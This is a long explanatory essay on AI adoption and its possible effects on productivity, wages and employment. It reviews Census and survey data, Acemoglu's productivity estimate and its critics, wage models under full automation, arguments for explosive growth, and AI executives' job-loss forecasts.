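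Other surveys have found much higher use. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census figures with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom were using generative AI for work in November 2025. For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of firms used AI.

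| Who uses AI | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|
| US businesses, to produce goods or services | September 2023 | 3.7% |
| US businesses, to produce goods or services | Late 2025 | about 10% |
| US businesses, for any purpose | November 2025 | 17.3% |
| US businesses, for any purpose | September–October 2026 | 24.6% |
| US businesses with at least 250 employees, for any purpose | October 2026 | 40.7% |
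| Individuals in the US, generative AI for work | November 2025 | about 41% |
| Firms in four countries | Published early 2026 | 69% |

The two rows for US businesses using AI for any purpose come from *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a chart of the Census data by the consultancy Kent Applied. The row for large businesses comes from *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (Willison, 2026), which averages the six latest surveys.

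The Census figure is low partly because it counts every business equally, and most businesses are small. If only the largest of ten firms uses AI, and it has 955 employees while the others have five each, then 10% of the firms use AI but more than 95% of the employees work at one that does. Larger businesses are more likely to use AI. Willison found that 23.8% of businesses with 20 to 49 employees used it, compared with 40.7% of the largest.

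The evidence is clearer on whether companies' use of AI is rising than on how widespread it is. In September 2025 the investment company Apollo published a chart of Census data that appeared to show large companies using AI less than before. Willison redrew the chart a year later and found that answers to the broader survey question showed use rising steadily in every size group.

AI Frontiers suggests watching health care to see whether rules and liability are holding AI back. Kent Applied shows that the share of health care and social assistance businesses using AI rose from 18.1% to 27.6% in the eleven months to October 2026, a faster rise than among businesses as a whole. Regulation has evidently not kept AI out of health care. But a clinic that uses AI to write letters counts as a user, so the increase is weak evidence of whether AI is taking over work that the law reserves for doctors.

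Most of this use is light. The executives in the four-country survey used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, according to Yotzov and colleagues, and nine in ten said it had not affected productivity at their firms over the past three years. A survey of US executives by Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Work*, found adoption "widespread but shallow". Those executives did report higher productivity, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. The gains also seemed to come more from innovation and new demand than from cutting costs, which is better for workers.

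Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) similarly find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that adoption is growing rapidly but most firms use AI very little or not at all. US productivity growth has picked up in recent years, but they think the causes mostly predate generative AI.

People have adopted AI faster than they adopted earlier technologies. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming found in *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024) that about 39% of working-age Americans had used it within two years of the first mass-market product. The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer 20% after three. Adoption has also been faster than at least one forecast based on earlier technologies. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) based its timeline on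 technologies such as the commercial web and cloud computing and, by Cunningham's summary, forecast that 40% to 50% of workers would use AI by the end of the first decade. Adoption reached the 41% in Allen's comparison only three years after ChatGPT's release, although that survey may count people who use AI less than the forecasters had in mind.

It is less clear that AI has spread faster in the sense that matters for productivity. David's figure for 1899 was the share of factory power that came from electric motors, rather than the share of factories that owned one. The nearest equivalent for AI is the share of work that people do with it. An executive who uses AI for 1.5 hours of a 40-hour week spends just under 4% of that time on it. The comparison is rough, since executives are not typical workers and a one-minute request can replace hours of work. But it suggests that AI spread as far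 in about three years as electric motors did in seventeen, and that most of its spread is still to come.

### Acemoglu's estimate

The best-known forecast of a small effect is simple enough to check by hand. Acemoglu (2024), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, starts from a rule called Hulten's theorem. If a task makes up a small part of the economy and becomes cheaper, total productivity rises by the task's share of the economy multiplied by the cost saving. A task that accounts for 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper raises productivity by 0.2%. For AI, this gives:

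gain in TFP = share of tasks exposed × share of those profitable to automate × average cost saving

Acemoglu calculated the share of tasks exposed to AI from ratings that Eloundou and colleagues had obtained from GPT-4. The model had estimated, in steps of a quarter, how much of each task AI could do with the help of extra software. Acemoglu counted a task as exposed only if the estimate was more than half, then weighted occupations by their total pay. This gave an exposed share of 20%.

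Acemoglu took his estimate that 23% of exposed tasks would be profitable to automate within ten years from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, AI that interprets images. He applied the figure to all the other exposed tasks too because he had no equivalent for other kinds of AI, though he admitted this was "not an innocuous step". Multiplying the 23% by the share of all tasks that are exposed gives 4.6% of all tasks.

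He estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two experiments. In one, people finished short professional writing tasks 40% faster with ChatGPT. In the other, customer service workers with an AI assistant resolved problems about 14% faster. The average, 27%, is a saving on labour, which makes up 53.5% of costs in the exposed work, so the saving on total costs is 14.4%.

0.20 × 0.23 × 0.144 = 0.0066

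AI would thus raise TFP by about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. A draft of the paper put the total at 0.71%, which AI Frontiers and others still quote.

Acemoglu thought that even this was probably too high, because the experiments involved tasks that are easy for AI to learn. Success is simple to measure in easy tasks, such as keeping records. In hard tasks, such as diagnosing, hiring or caring for someone, the right action depends on context and nobody may know for a long time whether it worked. He classed about 27% of the exposed work as hard and guessed that AI would save a quarter as much there, which lowered the productivity gain to 0.53%. He estimated that GDP would grow by somewhat more, around 0.9% to 1.2%, because higher productivity encourages investment.

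The inputs imply a rough limit on the work AI saves, though none of these figures is a forecast of employment. If AI saves 27% of the labour in 4.6% of tasks, it would save about 1.2% of the nation's paid work over a decade. The economy could easily absorb such a small, gradual loss, even if customers bought nothing extra.

### What happens when the inputs grow

Acemoglu wrote that the only change that would make a sizeable difference to the result was a larger share of affected tasks. This table keeps his 14.4% cost saving and varies the other two inputs:

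| Tasks exposed | Share of those profitable to automate | All tasks affected | TFP gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 4.6% | 0.66% |
| 20% | 50% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 40% | 23% | 9.2% | 1.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 20% | 2.9% |
| 60% | 50% | 30% | 4.3% |
| 60% | 80% | 48% | 6.9% |

Because the formula multiplies its inputs, moderate optimism about each one produces a very different forecast. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel used the same formula with their own reading of the research and got 0.68 percentage points a year, ten times Acemoglu's estimate. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity*, from the MIT Stone Center, where Acemoglu works, compares the inputs. Aghion and Bunel put exposure at 60%, the profitable share at 50% and the saving on labour at 40%, none of which is much more than three times Acemoglu's figure.

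Their inputs also imply that AI would save about 12% of all paid work over ten years, instead of 1.2%. At that scale, demand and new tasks start to matter a great deal for employment. Two economists can therefore agree about how labour markets work and still disagree about whether to worry, because they put different numbers into the same formula.

Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so it becomes less reliable as the changes grow. If a large part of the economy became far cheaper, spending would shift, and the shares used in the calculation would no longer be correct. The estimate also leaves out new tasks and any speeding up of science. Acemoglu set science aside because he thought large advances unlikely within ten years. That assumption looks less safe now. Carollo and colleagues write that AI already seems to be speeding up research and development, and cite OpenAI's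 solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. The ability to do such work might raise productivity, even though a proof by itself doesn't.

### Cunningham's criticism

Tom Cunningham objects that many economists forecast only the diffusion of AI and leave out whatever developers add while it is spreading.

This is partly true of Acemoglu's paper. The exposure ratings allowed for software that nobody had yet built on top of language models, but Acemoglu left falling costs out of his main estimate of the profitable share. He took his cost-saving figure from experiments published in 2023, one of which used ChatGPT-3.5, and applied it to the whole following decade.

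Other forecasters have reused Acemoglu's inputs. Cunningham lists an International Monetary Fund (IMF) study of Europe that used almost exactly the same exposure, profitable share and labour saving. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also used the 23% profitable share. These forecasts all rely on one number about computer vision, so their agreement that AI will have a modest effect is not independent evidence. The IMF economists looked only five years ahead because the method doesn't capture longer-term transformation, while Penn Wharton let the labour saving grow from about 25% to 40% over the coming decades and forecast a productivity gain of 1.5% by 2035, more than twice Acemoglu's.

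How much the omission matters depends on how fast AI is improving. Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index in October 2025 to measure this on paid work. They collected real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, product design and video animation, and gave agents the same brief and files that the freelancer had received. Human judges decided whether a client would find the agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

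Freelance projects don't represent the whole economy, because they include only work that a client can describe in writing and receive as a file. That leaves out nursing, plumbing and most of management. An agent that succeeds 41% of the time also fails most of the time, so someone still has to check its work. But when Acemoglu published his paper, agents could do almost none of this freelance work.

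Such progress could raise the exposed share abruptly because Acemoglu counts a task in full if AI can do three-quarters of it, but as zero if AI can do half. Suppose that, of 100 equally important tasks, 20 count in full and AI can do half of each of another 30. Exposure is then 20%, but it jumps to 50% if AI becomes able to do three-quarters of each of those 30. Nobody has published the same ratings for the models of late 2026, so the present figure is unknown, but it is very unlikely to be 20%.

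Costs have moved even faster. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling by about 92% a year, or 13-fold. In less than 18 months from January 2025, the price of scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science fell from about 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents. Acemoglu used a decline of only 10% a year, which he called "quite aggressive", when he considered how falling costs might raise the profitable share. In that scenario the share rises from 23% to 30%, and the TFP gain rises to about 0.9%.

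The two rates measure different things, however. Epoch AI tracks the price of running a model, while Acemoglu was writing about the full cost of having AI do a task, including data and programming. If running the model makes up a tenth of that cost, a 13-fold fall in its price reduces the total by only about 9% in the first year. The same fall in the second year saves less than 1%, because running the model is by then such a small part of the total. It also matters little to an employer whether an answer costs 30 cents or a fraction of a cent when the person who used to provide it earned $50 an hour. Cheaper models matter most for agents that work for hours at a time, and for firms that could not afford the better models before.

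The other costs may be falling too, though less is known about them. A company that wanted computer vision for one task usually had to collect images and train a system, but it can often use a general-purpose language model straight away. This is a good reason to doubt that the 23% figure applies to language models, whatever happens to prices.

### Acemoglu's defence

In June 2026 Acemoglu still expected a TFP gain of about 0.55% over the next decade and thought firms could profitably automate only about 5% of tasks in the near term, according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the ‘brainless’ AI discourse*. His main argument is that researchers have mostly tested AI on well-defined tasks with clear context, but most of the economy does not consist of such tasks. He thinks that models still can't read a room or make unexpected connections between fields, and that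 they fail where human judgement is most valuable. He told Lichtenberg that for really large productivity gains "we really, really need something close to AGI".

Acemoglu doesn't deny that AI has improved. In an October 2026 debate collected in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026), he wrote that current models have "impressive capabilities" but suggested that the companies may be creating "distorted intelligence rather than superintelligence". *Any 'huge productivity boom' from AI will take longer than tech expects* (Hemmadi, 2026) reports that he also thinks widespread automation won't arrive in the next few years, contrary to predictions by Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman.

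The evidence on adoption gives Acemoglu some support, since AI use is light and has so far had little measurable effect on productivity. He also gave a fair reason to expect delay in his paper, citing research that predicted firms would need 20 years or more to reorganise around digital technology. His argument that smaller firms' use of AI was unlikely to change quickly, because fewer than 1.5% of US businesses had invested in AI in 2019, has held up poorly. Nearly a quarter of businesses with 20 to 49 employees now use AI, although investing in it is a stricter test than using it.

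His point about artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a stronger reply to the forecasts of explosive growth than to Cunningham. Aghion and Bunel's inputs don't require machines that can do everything, and they produce an estimate ten times his. The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed weren't predicting AGI either, yet they expect AI to raise productivity at their firms by 1.4% in three years. They may be too hopeful, and they were probably thinking of output per worker, not TFP.

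Much then depends on whether tasks that are hard for AI stay hard. AI Frontiers contrasts Acemoglu's division of tasks into easy and hard with Anton Korinek's view that difficulty is a continuous scale, and that AI can do harder tasks as developers add computing power and data. The Remote Labor Index supports Korinek's view, because a good animation or product design has no simple measure of success. The index doesn't cover tasks that depend on knowing a particular patient or workplace, which Acemoglu stresses most.

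Some economists now expect AI to improve rapidly but be adopted slowly. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) write that they are "extremely bullish on AI" and that the explosion in capabilities technologists predicted is already happening. But they expect it to affect GDP with "long and variable lags". They think annual growth of 4% to 5% is a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and growth above 10% is extremely unlikely. Their baseline is far below what many technologists expect, though still far above Acemoglu's estimate.

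### Driving

Forecasters made both kinds of mistake about self-driving vehicles. In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), Frank Levy and Richard Murnane, two of the economists who developed the task model, gave driving as an example of work that computers could not easily take over. They argued that a driver turning left across oncoming traffic has to take in so much at once that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" a computer would need.

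This view was reasonable at the time. In March 2004 the US military research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles across about 140 miles of desert, and the best one got a little over seven. But five vehicles finished the following year's race, and in 2010 Google announced that its cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Levy and Murnane were right that nobody could write down all the rules, but they didn't foresee that engineers would get around the problem with machine learning.

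Technologists then made the opposite mistake. In 2016 a truck from the start-up Otto drove itself about 120 miles along a Colorado highway to deliver beer, and warnings about truckers' jobs multiplied. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla, said in 2017 that the effect on people who drive for a living would be "very disruptive and very quick". In 2019 he promised more than a million robotaxis within about a year, but Tesla had none in 2020.

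The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States rose from about 1.7 million in 2016 to about 2 million in 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. This was partly because self-driving trucks were not ready. One successful trip on a clear highway showed that a truck could drive itself, but a company can't remove the driver until the truck can cope with rain, roadworks and other people's mistakes almost every time. Even then, the truck would not do the whole job, because truckers also inspect their vehicles, secure freight and deal with customers, as Maury Gittleman and Kristen Monaco pointed out in *Truck-Driving Jobs: Are They Headed for Rapid Elimination?* (2020). They thought long-haul trucking would be much easier to automate than local deliveries, but that it accounted for only a minority of the jobs.

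Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, opened fully driverless rides to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to several other American cities. By spring 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week, about five times as many as a year earlier. If a full-time driver gives 100 rides a week, that is the work of about 2,500 drivers. This number is tiny for the country as a whole, but if it grew fivefold each year for four more years, it would exceed 1.5 million. Such growth is not guaranteed, because each new city requires mapping, vehicles, depots and often a regulator's permission.

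Trucks are further behind. In 2025 the company Aurora began hauling freight between Dallas and Houston with nobody in the driver's seat. Within weeks it put a person back in that seat because the truck's manufacturer asked it to, although Aurora said the system did not need one. The trip still employed somebody even though the truck could drive the route by itself.

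## Work and wages if machines can do every task

Economists and technologists most often misunderstand each other when they discuss what would happen if machines could do every task that people can, including physical work. Many technologists think nobody would then pay for human work. Economists often answer with comparative advantage, as Herbert Simon did in 1960. Their argument shows that some human work can remain worth paying for, but not that the pay would cover anyone's living costs.

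### A machine that is better at everything

The economics writer Noah Smith gives a popular version of the argument in the Noahpinion post *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*. He accepts that AI may become better than people at every job. In his example, some computing power can produce $1,000 of value when used to treat a patient, while a human doctor produces $200. But if the same computing power could produce $2,000 of value in electrical engineering, using it on the patient would waste $1,000, so the human doctor still treats the patient.

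This argument needs three premises:

1. Machine time is limited, so an hour spent on one task is lost to others.
2. The machines' lead over people is larger in some tasks than in others.
3. Employing a person takes up little or no machine time.

Suppose a machine can check 20 building plans an hour or hold 5 medical consultations, while a person can do only one of either. The machine is better at both, but it gives up four plans for each consultation and the person gives up only one. If there are 100 machine-hours and 100 hours of human work available, and patients want 100 consultations, the results are:

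| Who holds the consultations | Machine-hours left for plans | Plans checked |
|---|---|---|
| Machines, while people do nothing | 80 | 1,600 |
| People | 100 | 2,000 |

Each hour of human work adds four plans. A consultation will cost between one plan and four. At a lower price, people would rather check plans, and at a higher price, the machines' owners would rather sell consultations. An hour of human work therefore earns at least as much as it would have without machines.

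The conclusion follows from the premises, but the third premise gets harder to meet as machines improve. An hour of human consultations saves 12 minutes of machine time. If the machine spends more than 12 minutes briefing the person and correcting mistakes, hiring the person reduces output. For a machine 1,000 times as fast as this one, that limit falls to less than a second. People could still treat each other without involving a machine, but machine owners would have no reason to hire them.

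The proof also doesn't establish anything about living standards. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an online essay, points out that "there is no iron law of economics" guaranteeing a job for everyone who wants one, or pay above a given level.

### When firms can copy the machines

Smith's doctor keeps her patients because computing power is scarce. If firms could instead build as many machines as they liked at a constant cost, they would keep building until an hour of machine time rented for no more than it cost to provide. By then, machines would be holding consultations as well as checking plans. A person holds a fifth as many consultations per hour as a machine, so an hour of human work would earn a fifth of the price of an hour of machine time.

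The next table shows what happens as machines get cheaper, if a person's food and rent go on costing $30 a day.

| Cost of a machine-hour | Human hourly wage | Price of a consultation | Hours of work needed to pay for a day's food and rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | $20 | $20 | 1.5 |
| $10 | $2 | $2 | 15 |
| $1 | $0.20 | $0.20 | 150 |

An hour's wage always buys one consultation, because machines lower the price of a consultation at the same rate as they lower wages. But lower wages would buy less of anything machines can't make cheaper. Food and housing need land and energy, and so do data centres. Cheap machines would lower the cost of farming and building, but their data centres could also raise the price of land.

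In the extreme case, a machine-hour costs only the electricity it uses. If the machine draws one kilowatt, a person earns enough to buy 0.2 kilowatt-hours of electricity per hour, or 2 kilowatt-hours in a ten-hour day. A day's food of 2,000 calories contains about 2.3 kilowatt-hours of energy and takes more than that to grow, so this person can't afford enough food despite having a comparative advantage and a full-time job.

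Smith replies that abundant AI would make society so rich that demand for machine time would keep growing, so using it on the wrong task would always have a cost. That is true, but the cost could be only a few cents. As long as firms can build more machines at the same cost, competition will keep the price of machine time close to that cost, however rich their customers are.

Smith's better reply is that something specific to AI may limit how many machines firms can build. He cites Rock's law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little, so the main obstacles to making chips seem to be things that people don't need to live. When he reposted the essay in 2026, Smith stressed that he had said only that well-paid work was possible. He also suggested laws to stop data centres from taking too much of the land and energy that people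 need.

Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, by the researcher Matthew Barnett, adds land, W, to the classic growth model's formula for output:

Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

L now includes AI workers, while K and A are still capital and technology. The exponents add up to 1, and the wage is what one more worker adds to output. Suppose a is 0.6, b is 0.3 and c is 0.1. If AI multiplies the workforce by 100 and nothing else changes, the wage falls by 84%. If capital also grows 100-fold, the wage falls by only 37%, because only land is now in short supply. If technology then doubles productivity, the wage ends up 26% higher than at the start.

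Barnett therefore thinks wages could rise for many years after AI can do all work. He expects them to fall eventually, because technology can't improve forever. Even growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He puts the chance that wages fall below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100.

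The fall in wages follows from the formula if technology stops improving and land stays fixed, but the dates and odds are Barnett's guesses. He is writing about wages, not welfare. People whose wages fall could still live on dividends, government payments or charity.

### Wages on the way to full automation

Wages could also collapse before machines can do everything. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, rank tasks by how much computing power a machine needs to do them, and assume that machines take over the simplest ones first. Automation raises wages by increasing productivity, but it also displaces workers into fewer tasks, which lowers wages.

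They measure capital, K, in units that can each replace one worker in an automated task. Workers earn more than machines as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below K / (K + L), where L is the number of workers. With ten units of capital per worker, this threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. In one example with that ratio, wages rise until machines can do about 80% of tasks and then fall by about 85%, so someone watching wages during the long rise would have little warning of the fall.

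Investment can prevent the fall, because more capital makes the remaining human tasks more valuable. Wages therefore depend on whether investment keeps pace with automation. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios, taking the 5-year and 20-year timelines from an estimate Geoffrey Hinton gave in 2023.

| Scenario | What machines take over | What happens to wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | They rise with output, by about 2% a year |
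| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | They rise slightly, then collapse before machines can do everything |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | They collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks quickly, with a long tail of harder ones | They collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

Korinek and Suh prove that if there is a limit to how complex human tasks can be, wages collapse when machines reach it, however much people save and invest. If there is no limit, wages depend on the speed of automation. With the values they chose, wages grow fastest in the long run when machines take over 9% of the remaining tasks each year. If machines take over more than 18% a year, wages collapse even though there are always some tasks only people can do.

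The 18% is the long-run growth rate of capital in the model, not an estimate for the real economy. It comes from assumptions about how productive capital is, how fast it wears out and how patient savers are. The model also can't be used to determine whether human tasks have a limit. Korinek and Suh note that the brain's computing capacity is finite, which suggests that these tasks do have a limit.

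Shortages of land or minerals make the results worse for workers. If such resources earn 10% of income, wages peak after about 10 years even under business as usual, and after 25 years people earn no more than machines. Automating research has the opposite effect, since new technology makes everyone more productive and can restart wage growth after a collapse. Korinek and Suh did not model both forces together, so their theorems do not establish which would be stronger.

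### Pay measured in computing power

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), Acemoglu's co-author Pascual Restrepo works out what happens in the long run if AI can do all work and computing power keeps growing. He finds that machines eventually take over at least part of every task essential to growth, such as producing energy or doing science.

This is compatible with comparative advantage, even though that theory suggests people and machines should each specialise. Suppose machines did all the engineering and people did all the health care. Engineering would grow without limit while health care stood still, until it became worthwhile to use some machines for health care too. The same happens in trade when one country is much larger than the other. The large country makes both goods, and its costs set their prices.

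After that, a person's work is worth the computing power it saves. Suppose it takes 10 units of computing power to do one worker's job, and each unit produces $5,000 a year. The worker then earns $50,000 a year. In an economy with 1,000 such workers and 90,000 units of computing power, workers receive 10% of all income. If computing power grows to 990,000 units, each worker still earns $50,000, but workers' share of income falls to 1%. As computing power keeps growing, the labour share approaches zero without any fall in wages.

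Restrepo also proves that total wages end up at least as high as they were before AI. If they didn't, some workers could move to a zone without AI, produce what they used to and be better off. The proof assumes that only computing power and human skill are scarce. If workers in the zone also need land, they have to outbid the AI economy for it. Restrepo answers that combined income from wages and land would still rise, but that doesn't help a worker who owns no land.

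Restrepo's result is compatible with Korinek and Suh's wage collapse, though it sounds much more cheerful. In Korinek and Suh's basic model, wages after full automation equal wages with no automation at all. This is a collapse only compared with the high wages of an economy in which machines do many tasks and people are still needed for the rest, which is much closer to today's. Restrepo starts from an economy with no computing power. In *Discussion*, a reply to Restrepo, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) similarly write that it is unclear whether workers would gain from moving from today's partial automation to full automation, a benefit they call "much less assured".

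Even if total wages rise, some people will be worse off. Restrepo finds that when a shortage of computing power limits automation, firms automate gradually and workers have time to move to other tasks. When AI's ability is the limit, a breakthrough can lead to a task being automated suddenly. A worker whose last remaining task is automated like this loses the wage premium for being irreplaceable and has no other task to move to.

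Computing power still seems scarce by Restrepo's figures. He puts the economy's total at about 10^21 operations per second and a human brain at 10^16 to 10^18, so all computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 people. He also cites an estimate that the total could reach 10^54 in the long run. Thompson and colleagues doubt that computing power will keep growing as it has, because the price of a given amount of microprocessor performance fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. But they also report that better algorithms improved language models between 2014 and 2023 as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing power would have. Epoch AI's 2026 estimate of falling AI prices shows little sign of a slowdown so far.

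### The case for explosive growth

Fast growth wouldn't protect wages by itself. In Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios, after wages have collapsed, output eventually grows by 18% a year. But the speed of growth would determine how soon machines become plentiful and how much income there is to share with people who can't live on their wages.

*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) defines explosive growth as a rise in world output of more than 30% in a year. Its main argument for such growth is that firms could add AI workers by investing, whereas the human population grows slowly. More AI workers would produce more output, some of which would pay for still more AI workers. AI workers would also do research, and because everyone can use a new idea at once, doubling all inputs would more than double output.

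Erdil and Besiroglu show that the growth in AI workers could be enough even without new ideas. In their model, output grows by more than 30% a year if:

cost of an AI worker ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

If the brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, matching it with the hardware of the time would cost about $15,000. Growth is then explosive if s, the share of output that people save and invest, is at least 20%, a rate common in rich countries.

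Whether growth becomes explosive depends heavily on the cost of an AI worker. At $50,000 per worker, people would have to save about 46% of output. Restrepo's lowest estimate of the brain's computing power is ten times Erdil and Besiroglu's, which would raise the cost to $150,000. Explosive growth would then require people to invest everything they produce. Cheaper hardware or more efficient AI would bring the cost back down, so this is mainly a reason to doubt the timing of explosive growth.

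Economists usually reply that growth depends on the tasks machines can't yet do. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate with Tamay Besiroglu, the economist Matt Clancy compares invention to an assembly line on which every task is necessary. If machines do half the tasks instantly, the line moves no faster until the displaced workers help with the other half. It then moves twice as fast. If machines take over 1% of the tasks each year while inventions also get 1% harder, growth stays steady, as it has for a century.

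The same arithmetic can support Besiroglu's view. If machines do 90% of the tasks and everyone moves to the remaining 10%, output can rise tenfold. That adds about 2.3% a year if it takes a century, but about 26% a year if it takes ten years. Besiroglu expects rapid automation because a machine that can do whatever a person can would take over many tasks at once, without a separate invention for each. Clancy points out that the incentive to automate the remaining tasks has long been rising, yet economic growth has not sped up.

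Growth economists call these remaining tasks "weak links". Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that growth will accelerate only when machines take over the vast majority of them, which delays the large gains. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, a paper by Jones and Christopher Tonetti suggests that output will be 4% higher by 2040, with a growth explosion perhaps detectable after 2100. In their fastest scenario, growth reaches 13% by 2040, according to Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026). The blogger expects growth of at least 30% by then, because he thinks automation will happen earlier.

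Cunningham objects that such papers are in effect forecasts that full automation is decades away, and don't address what would happen once it arrives. This explains much of the misunderstanding between the two fields, since economists reject the forecast that full automation will come soon, while technologists think they are rejecting the hypothetical.

Cunningham also thinks slow adoption would make less difference than people expect. Suppose the number of AI workers doubles each year and potential output doubles with it. Even if actual output closes only 3.5% of its gap with potential output each year, it more than doubles within five years. He accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually slow growth, but his calculation leaves them out.

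Erdil and Besiroglu reviewed nine objections, including regulation and scarce resources, and found none of them decisive. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. In the debate with Clancy, Besiroglu estimated an 80% chance of sufficiently capable AI this century, and a 65% chance of explosive growth if such AI automates most tasks. Multiplying the two gives 52%, which is consistent with the roughly even odds in the review. Clancy put the chance of explosive growth under the same condition at 10% to 20%. The models' results follow from their assumptions, but all these odds are personal judgements about whether those assumptions will hold.

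### Work that people might keep

Firms may leave some tasks to people because automating them isn't worth the computing power, which might go to fusion energy or science instead. Restrepo calls work "supplementary" if the economy can keep growing without more of it, and suggests hospitality, crafts and live performance as examples. Fortune (2026) described it as work that "simply isn't important enough to bother replacing". Such work wouldn't lead to high pay, however, because firms would automate it if wages rose above the cost of the computing power needed to do it.

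The law could also reserve jobs for people. Korinek and Suh consider "nostalgic jobs", such as priest, judge and lawmaker, that society may prefer to leave to humans. With enough of these jobs, wages can keep growing even if machines could do every task. Korinek and Suh also simulated a government that slows automation to maximise wage growth. Wages rise instead of collapsing, and the economy loses little output at first, but it eventually loses almost all the output it could have had.

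Customers may also prefer a person for some work that a machine could do. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects that as machines make other goods cheap, people will spend more on what he calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, therapy, hospitality and art. He and Graelin Mandel ran an experiment in which people bid for art prints. People valued a print more if it was the only copy, by 44% for human-made art but only 21% for AI-generated art. Rich households already spend relatively more on services such as restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Some of that spending may reflect the lack of a good machine alternative, so it doesn't show what people would choose if they had one.

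Even a mild taste for human work could matter a great deal, as the economist Philip Trammell shows in Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026). In his example, people's satisfaction depends on machine-made goods, K, and human services, L:

satisfaction = 10 × (1 − e^(−K)) + (1 − e^(−L))

Machine-made goods can provide up to ten times as much satisfaction as human services. But each extra unit adds less than the one before, and machines can keep producing more while the number of people stays the same. With L fixed at 1, prices adjust so that spending divides like this:

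| Machine-made goods, K | Share of spending that goes to human services |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9% |
| 5 | 52% |
| 10 | 99% |

Trammell doesn't expect this to happen, because the formula assumes that nobody invents new machine-made goods. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their income on songs. Instead, people invented cars and smartphones. Human services also take up customers' time, so someone who prefers a driverless taxi won't take one with a driver even if it is free. Land, historical artefacts and other scarce things would also compete with human services for spending.

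Imas accepts that the labour share may fall, but thinks demand for human services will keep it above zero. Trammell thinks it will probably approach zero in the long run. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US output, and wages in the sector come to less than 0.6%. Neither forecast determines what a worker would earn, since a tiny share of an enormous economy could still be a good income. Trammell thinks wages could well rise as the labour share disappears, but could also fall to zero.

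## What employment data show so far, and how each side reads them

Employment data can test the best-known forecast of job losses from AI because it includes numbers and a deadline. In May 2025 Amodei told the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20%. That puts the deadline between May 2026 and May 2030. Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026) repeats the forecast in the same terms.

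The forecast job losses could happen without the forecast rise in unemployment. Suppose entry-level white-collar jobs make up a tenth of all jobs. If half of them disappear and everyone affected keeps looking for work without finding any, unemployment rises from 4% to about 9%. It would reach 20% only if many other jobs disappeared too. Unemployment could also hardly rise at all, if young people found other work or stayed in education.

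Amodei said "could" and gave no probability. The Daily Economy's *Are the Benefits of AI Worth the Risk of ‘White-Collar Bloodbath’?* quotes his scenario, in which cancer is cured, the economy grows by 10% a year and "20 percent of people don't have jobs". He was describing mass unemployment during a boom, which would look different from an ordinary recession.

### How AI executives have revised their forecasts

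Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath*, traces how Amodei's view has changed as he has restated it several times. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called AI a "general labor substitute for humans". He expected it to displace people starting with the least skilled, and warned of a lasting underclass of people who are unemployed or very badly paid.

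In May he sounded more like a labour economist. If AI automates 90% of a job, he said, the other 10% expands to fill people's time and makes them about ten times as productive. Whether that keeps everyone employed depends on whether demand grows about as much. In June he returned to his earlier warnings, arguing that large and lasting job losses might be "an intrinsic property of the technology", and called for wage insurance and a universal basic income. Anthropic makes a more conditional claim in a policy paper, that AI may become a general substitute for human labour if its capabilities keep advancing.

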